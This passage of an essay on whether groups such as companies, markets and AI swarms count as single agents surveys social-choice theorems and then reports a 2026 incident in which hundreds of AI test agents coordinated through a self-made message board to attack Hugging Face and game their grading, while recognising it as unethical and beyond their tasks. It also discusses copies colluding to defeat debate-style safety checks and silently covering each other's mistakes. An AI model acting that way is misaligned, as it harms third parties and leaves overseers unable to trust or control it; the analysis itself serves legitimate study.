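Members who want exactly the same thing do not automatically count as one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues give an example of this, which can be adapted to the electrical chain. The warehouse and the shops each choose between an old and a new labelling system, and both care only about the company's gain. The company gains 1 if both use the old system, 2 if both use the new one, and 0 if they use different systems, because then nobody can find anything.

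If both use the old labels, neither can improve the result by switching alone, so they may stay with the old labels forever. A single agent in charge of both would always choose the new ones. The simple model isn't a valid abstraction, because it has one possible outcome where the detailed model has two.

The departments can escape if each assumes that the other will respond to whatever it does, and chooses accordingly. The warehouse switches because it expects the shops to follow, and the shops switch for the same reason. The single-agent model then predicts correctly. Whether these two departments with the same goal form a collective agent therefore depends on how they reason.

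Kenton and colleagues' method gives a different answer about shared goals. When they applied it to a person and a robot with the same utility function, it assigned all the decisions to a single agent. They regard this as a mistake, caused by the example breaking one of the method's assumptions, and hope to correct it.

### Five countries and 1,000 voters

The largest example concerns countries that decide how much to pollute. In the simple model, each country is an agent with the utility function

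*U* = *Aq* − *Bq*² − *DQ*²,

where *q* is its own pollution and *Q* is the total for all countries. *A* measures how much the country gains from polluting, *B* how quickly its costs rise as it pollutes more, and *D* how much it suffers from the total. A country does best where a little more pollution would bring as much harm as benefit, which gives

*q* = *A*/(2*B*) − (*D*/*B*)*Q*.

Adding up this equation for all countries gives the total:

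*Q* = ½ Σ(*A*/*B*) / (1 + Σ(*D*/*B*)).

If two countries each have *A* = 10, *B* = 1 and *D* = 1, total emissions are 10/3, or about 3.33, and each country emits 5 − 3.33 = 1.67. If a campaign in the first country makes its citizens less keen on polluting industries and its *A* falls to 8, the total becomes 9/3 = 3. The first country now emits 4 − 3 = 1, and the second emits 5 − 3 = 2.

When the first country cuts its pollution by 0.67, the total falls by only 0.33, because the second country takes advantage of the cleaner air and pollutes a fifth more, although nobody intervened there. An observer who expected the second country to carry on as before would not have predicted this rise. The agent model does predict it, and a real country that didn't react would count against the model.

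Real countries contain people who disagree, so Jørgensen and colleagues simulated 1,000 citizens divided among five countries, with populations from 99 to 412. The citizens' utility functions had the same form, but each citizen had different values of *a*, *b* and *d*. Each country set its pollution by a vote. The researchers then reduced the citizens' *a* by different amounts, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated how much each country would pollute.

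Jørgensen and colleagues trained a neural network to translate the changes in 1,000 citizens into changes in five countries, using 1,000 interventions. They tested the resulting model on 500 new interventions and compared its errors with those of a baseline that always predicted no change in pollution. The table shows average errors, summed over the five countries.

| Voting method | How a country chooses | Error of country model | Error of baseline | Change in error |
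|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | Citizens report their preferences, payments make honesty worthwhile, and the country picks the level with the highest total utility | 0.062 | 1.254 | −95.0% |
| Median | The middle vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 | −88.6% |
| Random dictator | One citizen, drawn by lot, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | +9.3% |

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves result is mainly a check on the method. The country maximises the sum of its citizens' utilities, and that sum has exactly the same form as the country's utility function, so Jørgensen and colleagues knew in advance that the country was an agent. The small remaining error comes from the network's estimates.

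Median voting is more interesting because the formula was not guaranteed to fit. It seems to fit because a citizen's favourite level of pollution follows the same formula as a country's, with her own numbers in it. As long as the same citizen has the middle vote, the country does what she would do. The formula fails only when a tax, or pollution from abroad, puts someone else in the middle. A sceptic could therefore say that the country's goal is just the median voter's goal. A defender of the predictive test can accept this, since the country is still predictable as one agent.

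Under a random dictator, the observer doesn't know whose preferences will count. Each decision is perfectly rational from the dictator's point of view, but the country has no stable goal from one vote to the next. However, the 9.3 per cent is hard to interpret, because no model could predict who wins the draw and the baseline was nearly as bad. The definition of abstraction compares probabilities, whereas the simulation scored individual results, so a country does worse for being random as well as for lacking a goal.

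The baseline is also easy to beat, because it assumes that interventions have no effect. A stronger baseline would be a network that predicts pollution directly from the citizens' changes, without treating countries as agents, but Jørgensen and colleagues didn't test one. Their results show that the country model captures a lot of what happens under two voting methods, but not that it does so better than a process model of similar size.

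Such a model could still be useful. Working out how 1,000 voters in five countries will respond to one another can take a lot of computing, and nobody can rerun a real vote. With a model of five agents, one for each country, researchers can quickly predict, for example, how one country would react to another's policy.

### Agency and the frame of reference

The analyst has made many choices by this point, including which variables to use and how to simplify them. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that nobody can measure a system's agency without such choices, which they call a reference frame. They start from a common definition of an agent as something that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to the goal. In their view, each part of the definition depends on the frame:

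- **Boundary:** the physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick. Depending on what the person is doing, the stick may count as part of them or as part of their surroundings.
- **Source of action:** a bird flaps its own wings, but a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over isn't the source of its fall. Where an action seems to start depends on which causes are in the model.
- **Goal:** someone could describe a rock as trying to convince everyone that it is a rock. An extra principle has to exclude goals like this.
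- **Adaptation:** a program that matches its rival's prices adapts if any change in price counts, but not if only a change in its rule counts.

The choice of variables can change who seems to want what. Kenton and colleagues point out that if a model omits what an agent really cares about, their method will label whatever leads to it as the goal. The electrical chain's regional manager wants her bonus, which depends on units sold. An analyst who leaves the bonus out of the model will conclude that the manager wants to sell washing machines. This description works until head office changes what it pays her for. If the analyst also leaves out the manager's approval, the price will look like a decision.

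*a phylogeny of agents*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the idea to ant colonies, companies and markets. It observes that a financial market can look like collective intelligence or like chaos, depending on the viewpoint.

Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but an analyst can still test whether a system is an agent within a given frame. Similarly, a passenger on a train is at rest relative to the carriage and moving relative to the platform, and both facts can be measured. Once the analyst has chosen the variables and the translations, her predictions succeed or fail regardless of what she wants to believe. But if she chooses the frame after seeing the results, she can find an agent almost anywhere.

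The claim is more awkward for List, who argues that a company really is an agent if social science cannot do without referring to its goals. If a company is an agent in one frame and not in another, it is unclear which frame we should use to decide what it really is. List could answer that only the frames that give the best explanations count. Abel and colleagues mention predictive or explanatory power as one way to choose a frame, but say it is unclear which principles for choosing are defensible. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a precise definition of a reference frame and a formal proof to later work.

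### Equilibrium and real organisations

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* models groups in equilibrium, where everyone has already adjusted to everyone else and nobody can do better by changing policy alone. The analyst therefore needn't know how the members got there, but the models leave out the period of adjustment, which for a company may be most of the time. Learning programs can also cycle without ever settling. Two shops, for example, may undercut each other until neither makes a profit, raise their prices, and start again. An equilibrium model cannot represent such a cycle, even a perfectly regular one.

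To get around the problem, Jørgensen and colleagues suggest requiring only that members respond approximately well, or treating whole strategies as single moves in a larger game. They also propose applying the test to groups of language models. In one safety method, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge, and the method may fail if they secretly work together. A proof that the two cannot form a collective agent would give some assurance, but the present result applies only to members that never adapt.

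The researchers have not yet tried the test on a real combined system, and they describe the voting example as a proof of concept that puts simplicity before realism. The simulated citizens all have utility functions of the same simple form, and the researchers know every number in them, whereas nobody has those numbers for a company's staff.

A trial in the electrical chain would not need one. The company could switch off the pricing programs in ten regions, change the bonus in ten others, and leave the rest alone. Before the trial began, two teams would use the same data to forecast the results, one from the company's supposed goal and the other from its rules and incentives. If managers without programs turned to free delivery, as we would expect if the company's goal were market share, that would support the agent model. If sales campaigns stopped wherever the bonus changed, that would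 support the process model. Persuading a company to run the trial might be the hardest part, since it would have to give up sales in some regions.

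## Whether many members can have one set of goals and beliefs

An analyst who forecasts a company's behaviour from its goal assumes that the company has something close to one utility function and one set of probabilities for what might happen, and that both are fairly stable. Defenders of the process model can cite several theorems, mostly from economics, showing that consistent members can form an inconsistent group. The discursive dilemma is an example involving yes-or-no judgements, and the same problem arises with preferences and probabilities.

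### Votes that go in a circle

Suppose the electrical chain's three directors have a million pounds to spend on one of three plans.

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | New shops | Warehouse | Price cuts |
| Ben | Warehouse | Price cuts | New shops |
| Carla | Price cuts | New shops | Warehouse |

Anna and Carla prefer new shops to the warehouse, Anna and Ben prefer the warehouse to price cuts, and Ben and Carla prefer price cuts to new shops. Each director ranks the options in a clear order, but the board's majority preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

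The board prefers shops to the warehouse and the warehouse to price cuts, but it also prefers price cuts to shops, so a competitor who knew only the first two preferences would predict the third wrongly. If the board votes on two plans and then puts the winner against the third, the third plan always wins, so the chairman can get any result he likes by choosing the order. The board can also lose money. If it had chosen shops, a consultant could charge £1,000 each time to change the plan to price cuts, then to the warehouse, then back to shops. A majority might approve every change, and the company would have spent £3,000 to return to its original plan.

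In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether some other rule could turn the members' rankings into a ranking for the group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in their modern form:

- The rule works for any rankings the members might have.
- The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
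- There is no "dictator", a member whose strict preferences always become the group's.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two.

Arrow proved that no rule satisfies all five conditions when there are more than two options. Majority voting fails the second. The Borda count, for example, gives two points for a first place and one for a second. Every plan in the table then gets three points, so the board has a tie instead of a cycle. But the Borda count fails the last condition, and in other cases voters can help their favourite by ranking its main rival last.

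James Buchanan objected in 1954 that Arrow expected groups to have a kind of rationality that belongs to individuals. Arrow later replied that when a group has a consistent ranking, its choice doesn't depend on the path to it. Without such a ranking, the board's choice can depend on the order in which its chairman holds the votes.

The theorem also requires a rule to handle every combination of rankings, though many may never occur. If the three directors ranked the plans at random, without ties, only 12 of the 216 possible combinations would produce a cycle. Cycles are impossible among an odd number of voters whose preferences are "single-peaked", meaning that the options lie on a line, such as price cuts of 5, 10 and 15 per cent, and each director likes an option less the further it is from her favourite in either direction. The middle one of the directors' favourites then beats every other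 option, much as it did in the simulated countries that used median voting. Discussion may also help, since Christian List and colleagues found in 2013 that deliberation sometimes brings people's preferences closer to this pattern.

### One goal when members agree on the facts

Arrow's rules use only rankings, because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. A director who slightly prefers shops therefore counts as much as one who thinks that anything else would ruin the company. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, used more information, namely how people choose between gambles, and his result is much more favourable to group agents. Suppose that every member maximises expected utility, that the group does too, and that it never goes against a preference that all its members share. Then the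 group's utility function is a weighted sum of theirs:

*U* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ.

For instance, the managers in Leeds and York might have one delivery van between them on Saturday. Having the van all day is worth 30 to either manager, half a day is worth 20, and no van is worth 0. With equal weights of 0.5, sharing the van scores 20 and giving it to one shop scores 15, so the company shares it. If Leeds had a weight of 0.7, giving it the van all day would score 21, so the company would do that instead.

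*Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) notes that economists have long debated what the theorem means for ethics and fair distribution. Harsanyi's assumption that the group has consistent preferences matters more for the question of agency. Given that assumption, he proved what a group agent's goals must look like, but not that any particular group is an agent. The theorem doesn't set the weights, so the members have to settle them by bargaining or by rank. It also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities.

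### When members disagree about the facts

Suppose the Leeds manager thinks the chance of rain on Saturday is 0.9 and the York manager thinks it is 0.1. Under one proposal, Leeds gets the van all day if it rains, and York gets it if it stays dry. Each manager sees a 0.9 chance of getting the van, so each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, and both prefer this bet to sharing.

Head office tries to act as a single agent by giving the managers equal weights and averaging their forecasts to 0.5. The bet gives one manager 30 and the other 0 in either kind of weather, so its average score is 15 whatever the forecast. Sharing scores 20, so the company rejects the bet even though both managers want it. The company would accept the bet if it took the Leeds manager's forecast and gave her a weight of 0.9, which would raise the score to 24.6, but that would favour her too heavily for this to be much of a compromise.

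*The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making* (Hylland and Zeckhauser, 1979) proves that a rule for combining members' beliefs and values can meet three requirements only if it takes the group's beliefs from a single member. The group's beliefs must depend only on the members' beliefs, and its values only on the members' values. The group must adopt any belief on which all members agree. It must also never choose an option when another would be better for some members and worse for none.

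Hylland and Zeckhauser looked for a general rule, but the difficulty can arise even for one fixed set of opinions. Mongin (1995) showed in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* that under weak versions of the unanimity requirement one member has to be a dictator, and that under a strong version there is no solution. His proofs assume that the members' beliefs or values differ in a certain technical sense. Without this assumption, some compromises may work.

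Vague beliefs don't fully solve the problem either. If each manager accepts a range of probabilities for rain, the company can take both managers into account as long as the ranges overlap. But Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, proves that if people also find some probabilities in their range more plausible than others, the group has to ignore somebody unless there is a probability that all of them find most plausible. So if the Leeds manager's best guess was 0.55 and the York manager's was 0.54, the company would still have to ignore one of them.

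But it isn't obvious that a company should respect every unanimous preference. The two managers agree on the bet only because they disagree about the weather, and at least one has a poor forecast. Economists call this "spurious unanimity", and *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) uses a similar pair of options to prove another impossibility result. Some have proposed that a group should respect agreement only when it doesn't depend on conflicting beliefs. Under that weaker requirement, the company can average the managers' forecasts and share the van.

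### Weights that follow the better forecast

Andrew Critch instead keeps the requirement to respect unanimity and gives up the single forecast. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), he asks how a machine should act for two owners with different beliefs, such as two countries or a couple with a domestic robot. He looks for efficient policies, which cannot be made better for one owner without being made worse for the other. Such a policy must judge each owner's interests by that owner's beliefs. It must also multiply the weight on each owner's interests by the probability that owner gave to what the machine later observes.

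If the two managers start with equal weights and it rains, the new weights are in the ratio

0.5 × 0.9 : 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45 : 0.05,

which is 0.9 for Leeds and 0.1 for York when we scale them to add up to 1. Giving Leeds the van now scores 27 and sharing it still scores 20, so Leeds gets the van. If it stays dry, the weights are reversed and York gets it. The policy thus carries out the bet that both managers wanted. (The numbers come from Critch's own example, in which a robot divides a cake between two people who disagree about what colour its sensors will show.)

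No fixed weights could do this. If Leeds had a weight below one third, York would get the van in any weather. Between one third and two thirds they would always share it, and above two thirds Leeds would always get it. So the company can't act on one fixed utility function and also give both managers what they want.

After the rain, the change in weights gives the Leeds manager more influence over what the company tries to achieve, as well as over what it expects. If the managers make the same forecasts for a second Saturday and it rains again, her weight rises to about 0.99. If it is dry instead, the weights return to where they started.

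An observer who worked out the company's priorities before the rain would make bad predictions afterwards, but one who knew the original agreement and both forecasts could predict everything the company did. Critch's proof provides a single agent that would behave in the same way. This agent believes that either rain is likely and only Leeds's interests count, or rain is unlikely and only York's count, but it is unsure which. Rain makes the first possibility more probable. This would be an odd belief for a person to hold, since the weather is not evidence of whose interests matter, but it predicts the company's behaviour. A group with shifting priorities can therefore still count as an agent by a predictive test.

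Critch assumes that the managers know each other's forecasts and still disagree. If the Leeds manager had seen a weather report, her colleague would do better to ask about it than to bet against her. The managers might also lie about their forecasts or how much they need the van. Efficiency doesn't determine the starting weights, because a policy that serves only Leeds is also efficient.

### The market as one consumer

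Macroeconomists often model millions of consumers as one "representative" consumer who maximises a single utility function. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, argued that economists should abandon this approach.

His main evidence is the Sonnenschein-Mantel-Debreu theorem, developed in the 1970s. It assumes consumers with ordinary textbook preferences, each with a stock of goods to trade. A consumer's excess demand is what she wants at given prices minus what she already has, and the market's excess demand is the sum across consumers. Only three properties are certain to carry over from the consumers to the market. Demand doesn't jump when prices change slightly, the value of what people want to buy equals the value of what they want to sell, and doubling all prices leaves demand unchanged. Gérard Debreu showed that any pattern of demand with these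 properties could come from some group of textbook consumers, provided that no price is close to zero.

The market's choices may therefore be inconsistent. A textbook consumer who picks one basket of goods when she could afford another never picks the second when she could afford the first, but a market can. Suppose a tea drinker and a coffee drinker have £100 between them, and a packet of either costs £1. If the tea drinker has £80 of the money, they buy 80 packets of tea and 20 of coffee. If she has £30, they buy 30 of tea and 70 of coffee. Their tastes, the prices and the total money are the same in both cases, yet their combined purchases differ. In a real market, a change in prices can shift wealth in this way, because a higher price for tea enriches people who own tea.

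Kirman and Koch proved in 1986 that the market can behave just as strangely even when all consumers have the same preferences and almost the same income. So a market of identical AI traders with slightly different budgets need not act like one trader.

Kirman also warns against trusting a representative who fits past data. In one of his examples, a rule change limits how far investors can borrow to buy shares. The limit affects only some investors, so the representative investor from before the change no longer makes the same choices as the market. The test for causal abstraction should detect this kind of failure. A model can also predict what a group does and still be wrong about what its members want. In another example, which Jerison constructed in 1984, the representative always makes the group's choices but prefers one of two situations while every member prefers the other.

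Economists can usually find a single agent to represent a group, but that agent may have unusual preferences. In *Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?*, An, Chang and Kim (2008) built a model economy of varied households. A single household could reproduce that economy's fluctuations only if its tastes were unstable or its utility function broke the usual assumption that each extra unit is worth less than the last. In *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, Jackson and Yariv asked when a representative agent can have the same kind of preferences as the people it represents. One of their conditions is that utility is linear in what people receive, so that the thousandth pound is worth as much as the first.

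Variety can also make a group's behaviour more regular than that of its members. One shopper may refuse to buy a washing machine at £401 but buy it at £400, so her demand jumps. If ten thousand shoppers have different price limits, total demand changes smoothly. Kirman describes results in which, given a suitable spread of incomes, total demand for a good always falls when its price rises, even though this isn't true of every individual. The market may then be easier to predict than any of its shoppers, even though it has no goals.

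### Groups that nobody can exploit

The consultant could exploit the board because the board's preferences were circular. "Coherence theorems" generalise this point, and people often take them to prove that a system without a utility function must be exploitable or wasteful. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, therefore tried to work out the utility function of financial markets, which are very hard to exploit. He recalls in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022) that he found even ideal markets don't maximise expected utility.

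His explanation in *Why Subagents?* (2019) is that a market's choices depend on its history. Past trades leave some people richer than others, and the market will hold different assets depending on who is richer, even if prices end up the same. The traders will not give their wealth to one another, so the market keeps whatever distribution it has.

Wentworth compares this to a committee in which every member has a veto. Suppose one member wants pepperoni on a shared pizza and the other wants mushrooms. The committee keeps whichever it already has. It isn't indifferent, because an indifferent committee would switch for a little extra cheese, and this one might refuse. No utility function over the two pizzas describes its choices, yet it will never accept a series of trades that ends where it started. Wentworth showed that such a committee can represent any preferences without cycles if the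 number of options is finite.

If the electrical chain's board required unanimity, the consultant could not sell it any change of plan, because some director would rank each new plan below the old one. But the board would then stay with whatever plan it started with. Allan Gibbard found a similar drawback to relaxing Arrow's conditions. If only the group's strict preferences have to be consistent, and the other conditions stay in place, there will always be one or more members who can each veto the group's preferences.

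In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth took back the claim that such a committee loses nothing. Nate Soares had convinced him that the members could gain by making contracts. In the post's example, John and David share a pizza, and either can veto an exchange.

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to John | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Value to David | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John vetoes any switch from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any switch from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose these vetoes leave them with mushroom 40 per cent of the time and each of the others 30 per cent. Each could agree to give up his veto with some probability, so that they switch from mushroom to anchovy in 10 per cent of cases and from anchovy to pepperoni in another 10. They then get mushroom 30 per cent of the time, anchovy 30 and pepperoni 40. John's average utility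 rises from 2.0 to 2.1 and David's from 1.9 to 2.0. Once they have made every agreement that benefits both, they should behave like one agent with one utility function.

The tea and coffee drinkers could do something similar by agreeing to pool their money and always split it equally. They would then spend half on tea and half on coffee whatever the prices, like a single shopper with that habit.

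*Why Not Subagents?* acknowledges that bargaining may break down and that the argument assumes shared beliefs about future offers. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected in a comment on the piece that it considers only committees that compare each offer with what they currently have. A committee that planned ahead might avoid the loss without adopting a single utility function.

If the argument from contracts holds, it may apply better to companies than to markets. Strangers in a market can't foresee every change in their wealth or insure one another against it. In a company, the Leeds manager has agreed, in exchange for a salary, to accept some decisions she would otherwise veto. Contracts like hers may make some firms behave like individuals, although Jensen and Meckling saw the firm's web of contracts as a reason not to treat it as an individual.

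### What the theorems imply about agency

None of this proves that groups can't be agents, because people would fail the same test. *Why Subagents?* describes someone who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, and Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. Wentworth thinks human behaviour in general depends heavily on what came before, yet we successfully predict people by their goals. A defender of the process model could reply that groups are much less consistent than people, which may be true of a market or a divided board, but the theorems don't measure how inconsistent real groups are.

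Groups can also become more consistent by adopting a rule, though every rule has a cost.

| Rule for the electrical chain | What it achieves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Anna decides | The company is as consistent as she is | The others count only when she is indifferent |
| The directors use a Borda count | There are no cycles, though there may be ties | Directors may gain by misreporting their rankings |
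| Every change of plan needs unanimity | Nobody can lead the board in a circle | It may get stuck with a plan that most directors dislike |
| Head office averages the forecasts | All the shops plan for the same weather | The company rejects some plans that every manager wants |
| Weights follow the better forecast | Nobody could do better without someone else doing worse | The company's priorities change with events |

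A company can have a goal that doesn't come from its members' preferences. If the chain's founders wrote into its charter that growth comes before dividends, the staff may work for growth because they are paid to. Arrow's and Harsanyi's theorems concern goals that a group derives from its members' preferences, so they don't rule out a goal of this kind.

They do rule out the inference that a group must have consistent goals because each of its members does. If a group behaves consistently, there has to be a reason, such as similar preferences, shared beliefs, a voting rule or a set of contracts, and the goal may last only as long as that reason does. Suppose the electrical chain's board votes on the same three plans every year and always introduces price cuts last, so that price cuts always win. After ten years, a rival would reasonably conclude that the company wants to be cheap. Then a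 new chairman introduces new shops last, and the company starts opening shops although no director has changed her mind. The rival could have predicted this from the order of the votes, but not from the goal that had explained the previous ten years.

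## Whether groups of AI agents behave as one agent

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents worked together for several days without a voting rule, contracts or an instruction to cooperate. OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software, and some of the agents ended up attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, nonprofit organisations that study risks from AI, spent six days at OpenAI going through the records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes how the group organised itself.

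### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. On the evening of 8 July, one of them started a message board. More than 50 agents were using it within a few hours, and by 13 July roughly 1,200 had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended because of a mistake in the test, so they looked for another way to pass. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face to try to learn how the grading worked.

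The agents divided the work among themselves. One of them, the successor to the board's founder, handed out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of those on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted an assignment often passed parts of it on. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator. The group also used signals such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to protect shared tools. Even so, agents sometimes duplicated one another's work or came into conflict.

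Some agents gave up their own runs for the group by trying experiments that could teach the others something but would probably make their own tasks impossible to finish. Recruiters looked for agents with little of their budget left and pressed them to volunteer. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some results that a single agent of similar ability could not have reached even with a very long run.

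Critch's production web has no way to make a member sacrifice itself for the whole, while this group apparently had one. But the agents that sacrificed themselves often had little to lose. An agent with an impossible task and little budget left had almost no chance of passing anyway, and at least one recruiter used this as an argument. A sacrifice by an agent with a good chance of passing would be better evidence of a collective agent.

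The group was also better at changing its plans than Pettit's strangers on the beach. When one agent found a promising way into Hugging Face on 11 July, hundreds of others dropped their projects to work on it. Activity fell sharply the next day, after many runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators that the investigators could identify. A company might have replaced its managers and carried on. We can't tell how much this group depended on its coordinators, though, because it lost many ordinary members at the same time and the attack had produced little that helped with the grading.

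Other details fit Critch's idea of a process that unfolds the same way whichever agents carry it out. Agents had started another message board about five hours before the main one, and *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (2026) reconstructs an earlier episode in which agents coordinated through a public wiki. So if the founder of the July board had not found a way to post messages, another agent probably would have.

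The figures are approximate. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their data also lack a small part of what the agents they studied wrote and did.

### One mind, a trained habit or many copies

Each of the July agents had its own task and its own grade, and a general way to cheat would have helped all of them. An observer could therefore predict much of their cooperation from what each was trying to achieve for itself. In CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"?*, the AI safety researcher David Krueger compares such a group to a colony of bees, which "may even be better viewed as having one single mind", and Pettit also treats a hive much like a single animal. But a worker bee, unlike the July agents, has hardly any interests apart from those of its group.

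Individual grades don't fully explain why the agents joined the attack. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised it as unethical and outside their tasks. They joined because they expected the research to be widely useful and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

That inclination may come from training. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has said in interviews that the company now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools to send messages and encourages them to reach objectives together. According to the website Understanding AI, he also said that earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone and lost concentration when messages arrived. If Brown is right, each agent brought a habit of cooperation to the board, much as trained lifeguards who have never met can work together on a rescue. These individual habits would explain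 the cooperation without assuming that the group has a goal of its own.

The agents were also "mostly clones", according to Understanding AI, although they ran on at least two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal one. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* notes that agents may appear to coordinate when they are only acting alike because they share a model. It also cites experiments in which models coordinated without communicating after learning that their partners ran the same model, although they did worse in groups of more than a few.

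During the attack, over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board quickly joined in. The similarity between agents could explain most of that participation, but it can't explain the division of labour, because similar agents did different things and used messages to settle who did what. The agents therefore did coordinate, although the high participation rate may be very weak evidence of it.

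The copies also duplicated one another's work. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, estimated how much groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents lose this way. In the formula economists use for human teams, *N* workers progress as fast as *N*^λ workers would if none of their effort were wasted. Ord put λ between 0.5 and 0.7, about the same as for people. With λ = 0.6, a hundred agents work about 16 times as fast as one. This looks more like an ordinary team than a single mind that gives every part its own job. Teams may still achieve things that individuals can't. Researchers at Microsoft and UC Berkeley recently found that teams scored higher on some benchmarks even when a single agent had plenty of time and resources. But Tran and Kiela mostly did not find such an advantage on their reasoning questions.

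### What counts as one AI

All these readings assume that we know how many AIs were on the board. Jan Kulveit's *The Pando Problem* questions this assumption. Pando is a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspens in Utah that grow from one root system. Each trunk is in one sense an individual, since the others stay standing if someone cuts it down, but in another sense the whole grove is a single organism weighing 6,600 tons.

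Kulveit thinks AI systems are at least as hard to count. "The AI" could mean the partner in one conversation, a trained model with all its copies, a family of models that keeps its name and character through updates, or the character itself. One model can play several characters, and developers could probably train a different model to play an existing character fairly well. It may also sometimes be useful to treat all current AI systems as a loose collective, since they learned from similar data in similar ways.

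The choice affects what happened in July, including whether anyone made a sacrifice.

| What counts as one AI | How many were on the board | What it meant when an agent gave up its run |
|---|---|---|
| A running copy | About 1,200 | The AI gave up its own chance of passing to help others |
| A model with all its copies | At least two | The AI used up one of its attempts to improve the rest |
| The whole group | One | The AI lost a part, as an aspen grove loses a trunk |

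On the second and third readings, there was no self-sacrifice. Anyone who cites the sacrifices as evidence for a collective agent therefore has to assume first that the running copies are the individuals.

Kulveit warns that people who picture an AI as a human individual may make two opposite mistakes. They may expect its goals to be steadier than they are, although its behaviour depends heavily on context. They may also overlook cooperation between systems that look separate. He suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and making the hands fence. A real fight is hard because whatever controls the left hand knows what the right hand is about to do. Safety methods that set one AI against another could fail in a similar way.

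Agents might cooperate in this way without exchanging messages. Suppose two copies of a model each have to decide whether to report the other's mistake. If one copy expects the other to stay silent, it can take this as evidence of what it will do itself, and both may stay silent. Kulveit compares this to believing in the same prophecy. He explains how such cooperation could work but doesn't measure how often it happens.

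Lawyers face the same difficulty. *How to Count AIs* points out that when an AI causes harm, a court must first ask which AI did it, and that even a "single" agent today is often several copies running on more than one model.

### Agreement through conformity

Nobody can now separate the effects of similarity, training and messages in the Hugging Face incident, but experiments can control what each agent knows and hears. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) studied groups whose members had almost no information except one another's opinions.

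The experiments used nine language models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, on subjects from immigration policy to cats and dogs. In a typical run, 50 copies of one model each held one of two opinions. At every step the program picked one copy at random, showed it which opinion each of the others supported and asked which it wanted to support. The copies had no memory of earlier steps and did not see their own previous answers.

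Let *m* be the share of the group that supports opinion A minus the share that supports B. The chance that an agent chooses A was close to

*P* = ½ {tanh[β(*m* + *h*)] + 1}

for almost all the models and opinions. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and *h* measures the model's own leaning, with positive values favouring A.

With β = 2 and *h* = 0.2, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses A with a probability of 0.69, so the group drifts towards A. But if 90 per cent already support B, *m* is −0.8 and the probability falls to 0.08. Support for B then settles at about 94 per cent, although every member individually leans towards A.

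De Marzo and colleagues took this formula from the physics of magnets, which also supplies the phase diagram, a chart of the conditions under which a group can get stuck. A group can stay on the side its members lean against only if β is above 1 and the size of *h* is below

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β).

For β = 2 this limit is about 0.27, so a leaning of 0.2 is too weak to free the group and a leaning of 0.3 is strong enough. The researchers checked the boundary by starting groups on the "wrong" side, using 20 opinion pairs per model and ten runs per pair. The boundary correctly separated the groups that stayed on that side from those that returned. More than 60 per cent of the pairs lay in the danger zone for Google's Gemma 3 27B, and about 30 per cent for the version of ChatGPT they tested.

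Outsiders can manipulate a group's opinion by adding agents that always support the other side. In one run, the researchers added 35 agents that always supported the less favoured opinion to a group of 50. The group adopted that opinion and kept it after the added agents were removed. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect. For some pairs of opinions, adding agents equal to less than 10 per cent of the group is enough to change its opinion.

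"Misalignment" in this study only means that a group ends up on the opposite side from the one it would choose after an even start, and the opinion need not be harmful. The result is a clear case of correlated behaviour without a shared goal. The same 50 agents can settle on either opinion depending on their history, so β, *h* and the starting position would predict their behaviour better than any goal attributed to the group.

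A group can also be biased when its members aren't. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) defends experiments in which agents that showed no bias when tested alone developed a collective bias as they interacted and built up memories. Critics had suggested that such agents might be reproducing patterns from their training data. The reply points out that the strength and direction of the bias vary from model to model. Neither side's explanation requires the group to have a collective goal.

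### Large groups that split into camps

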